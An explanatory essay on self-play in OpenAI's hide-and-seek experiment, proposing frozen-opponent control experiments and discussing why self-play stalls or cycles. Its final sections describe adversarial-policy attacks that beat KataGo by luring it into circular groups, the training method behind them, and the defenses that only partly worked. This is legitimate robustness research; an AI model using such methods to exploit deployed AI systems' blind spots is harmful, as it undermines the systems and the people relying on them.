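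The researchers also ran the tests on policies saved at each of the six stages. On the task of locking a box and returning, scores rose with every stage, and the final policy did 20% better than the first. Scores on the two building tasks showed no such pattern, and a policy from the running-and-chasing stage, before the agents had used any tools, did about as well as the later ones. Reaching the box-surfing stage therefore doesn't seem to have made agents better at handling objects in general.

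These tests bear on a disagreement among researchers in 2019. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to imitate evolution, which fits creatures to one niche, or the ability of humans and other animals to solve new problems. The transfer results suggest that the agents were fitted to a niche, though not an extremely narrow one. Without more training, they could play with four to six hiders or with extra ramps, and the hiders' reward fell only gradually, but these were still games of hide-and-seek.

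Bowen Baker of OpenAI said the agents were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient". He compared a new skill to a beneficial mutation that puts pressure on other organisms, but he did not claim the game was a reliable model of evolution. His co-author Igor Mordatch thought the behavior seemed humanlike but said it wasn't clear that the agents organized their knowledge in a humanlike way.

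Mordatch was more confident when he answered Wojciech Jaśkowski's doubt about whether the work was new. He maintained that hide-and-seek differed from games like Dota 2 because the agents had room to grow and had taught themselves to make their own tools. "Make" overstates what they did, since OpenAI supplied the boxes, the ramps and the ability to lock them. Box surfing supports his view better, because the agents used a box in a way nobody had planned. The experiment is therefore new in what the agents did rather than in its methods, and how much that matters depends partly on whether they needed an opponent to do it.

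### Seekers against frozen hiders

OpenAI compared training with an opponent to training without one, but did not include a control in which the opponent doesn't learn. To run that control, researchers could save the policy just after ramp defense appears, give the hiders a frozen copy, and continue training only the seekers. The hiders would keep building forts and locking ramps but would never improve.

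A full experiment could have three versions, all starting with seekers from the same saved policy:

| What the seekers face | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Hiders that keep learning | How long surfing takes in ordinary self-play |
| Hiders frozen after learning ramp defense | Whether the hiders' later learning matters |
| A ready-made fort with a motionless hider inside and ramps already locked at the edge | Whether the arrangement of objects is enough |

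If seekers learned to surf about equally quickly in all three cases, the hiders contributed nothing more after locking the ramps, and a designer could have produced surfing without competition by setting up the right arena. If surfing took much longer to appear against frozen hiders, the hiders' gradual improvement during the plateau must have helped. Surfing might instead appear sooner against frozen hiders, because learning hiders may get better at stopping seekers from reaching loose boxes.

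Each version would need several runs because the waiting times may vary a lot, and each run could take about three days at OpenAI's training speed.

Starting the seekers from scratch would be a harder test. An untrained seeker facing expert hiders would lose nearly every game by the maximum score and have almost nothing to learn from. The seekers could instead play first against hiders saved early in training, then against later versions as the seekers improve.

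*SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models on two-player text games to improve their reasoning, and found that self-play worked better than training against fixed opponents, which were the existing language models Mistral and Gemini. Models trained against a fixed opponent learned to exploit its unchanging habits. That is a drawback when the goal is general reasoning, but a seeker trying to get past ramp defense needs to exploit just one such habit. The *SPIRAL* results therefore don't imply that frozen hiders would prevent surfing.

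### Where self-play stops

Self-play doesn't guarantee continued progress. In rock-paper-scissors, players who keep switching to the best reply go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. They face a new challenge each time but learn nothing lasting. Leibo and colleagues describe this as an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail".

Hide-and-seek could cycle in a similar way. If hiders always lock the ramps, seekers may stop trying to use them. Hiders then have no reason to lock them, and once they stop, ramps become useful again. The six published stages don't repeat, perhaps because seekers need a ramp to surf and so had a reason to keep climbing ramps.

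Forgetting makes cycles more likely, because a new policy that has forgotten an old threat can lose to it again. To prevent this, successful self-play systems generally include a wide range of older policies among the opponents. But some forgetting is harmless. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, rediscovered several standard human move sequences and later dropped some of them in favor of new variations.

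Self-play also stops producing new strategies when neither side can find a better reply to the other. Leibo and colleagues expect this in games with few strategies, where the players should approach a Nash equilibrium. In games with a huge number of strategies, such as Go and chess, they think self-play can keep producing new ones. Baker and colleagues placed hide-and-seek closer to the games with few strategies. They described its range of strategies as "inherently bounded" and thought that more training would probably not take agents beyond the sixth strategy.

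The researchers may be right, but they had also expected the sequence to end earlier, at ramp defense. An agent that can't find a better reply behaves the same whether none exists or one exists but takes six unlikely steps. During the plateau, hide-and-seek seemed to have reached an equilibrium, although a seeker that surfed could have beaten the hiders' defense at any time.

### The weakness that Go programs missed

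The clearest example of self-play missing a weakness comes from Go. KataGo is an open-source program that learned by playing itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against frozen copies of it. The attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

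The attackers were not good at Go and lost to human amateurs. They beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large circular group of stones and then capturing the group. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games without help from a computer.

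KataGo had played an enormous number of games without learning to avoid this. Wang and colleagues explain that self-play tends to train away the easy exploits, so the ones that remain are hard to find. When a program plays itself, both sides also misjudge circular groups in the same way, so they rarely attack a vulnerable one, and building it rarely leads to a loss.

Training against a frozen opponent avoids this problem because the attacker only has to find one weakness, not play well in general, and the opponent can't learn to fix it. Wang and colleagues started with early versions of KataGo, because untrained attackers would almost always have lost to the full program, and moved on to stronger versions as the attackers' win rate rose.

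KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. This worked against the original attacker but not against one that had trained further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense on later versions of KataGo, along with two other defenses, by training new attackers against each. In the table, visits measure how much the defending program searches before each move.

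| Defense | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Starting some training games from circular positions | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training attackers and defenders in turn | 81% | 512 |
| The same nine rounds | 4% | 4,096 |
| A different kind of network, a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The nine rounds of training clearly helped against the new attacker when the defender searched more deeply, but the last attacker from those rounds still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. All of these attackers used variations on circular groups that a human would find about equally easy to counter. The defenders had learned to stop particular versions of the attack but not circular-group attacks in general.

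Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way may discourage exploration. Their vision transformer experiment makes the earlier networks' design an unlikely explanation, but they did not train a comparable program without self-play, so the weakness could also come from deep learning more generally. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might expose more weaknesses than training against a single copy of the program.

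The same method could test whether surf defense is the last strategy in hide-and-seek. Researchers could freeze the final hiders and train several new groups of seekers against them, starting with easier hiders from earlier stages. If the seekers found a seventh strategy, that would show self-play had stopped too soon. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence that surf defense is the last, because Wang and colleagues' attackers had an advantage that seekers lack. They could query KataGo's network to predict its replies and search ahead before choosing a move, while seekers trained with PPO would have to find a new strategy by chance.
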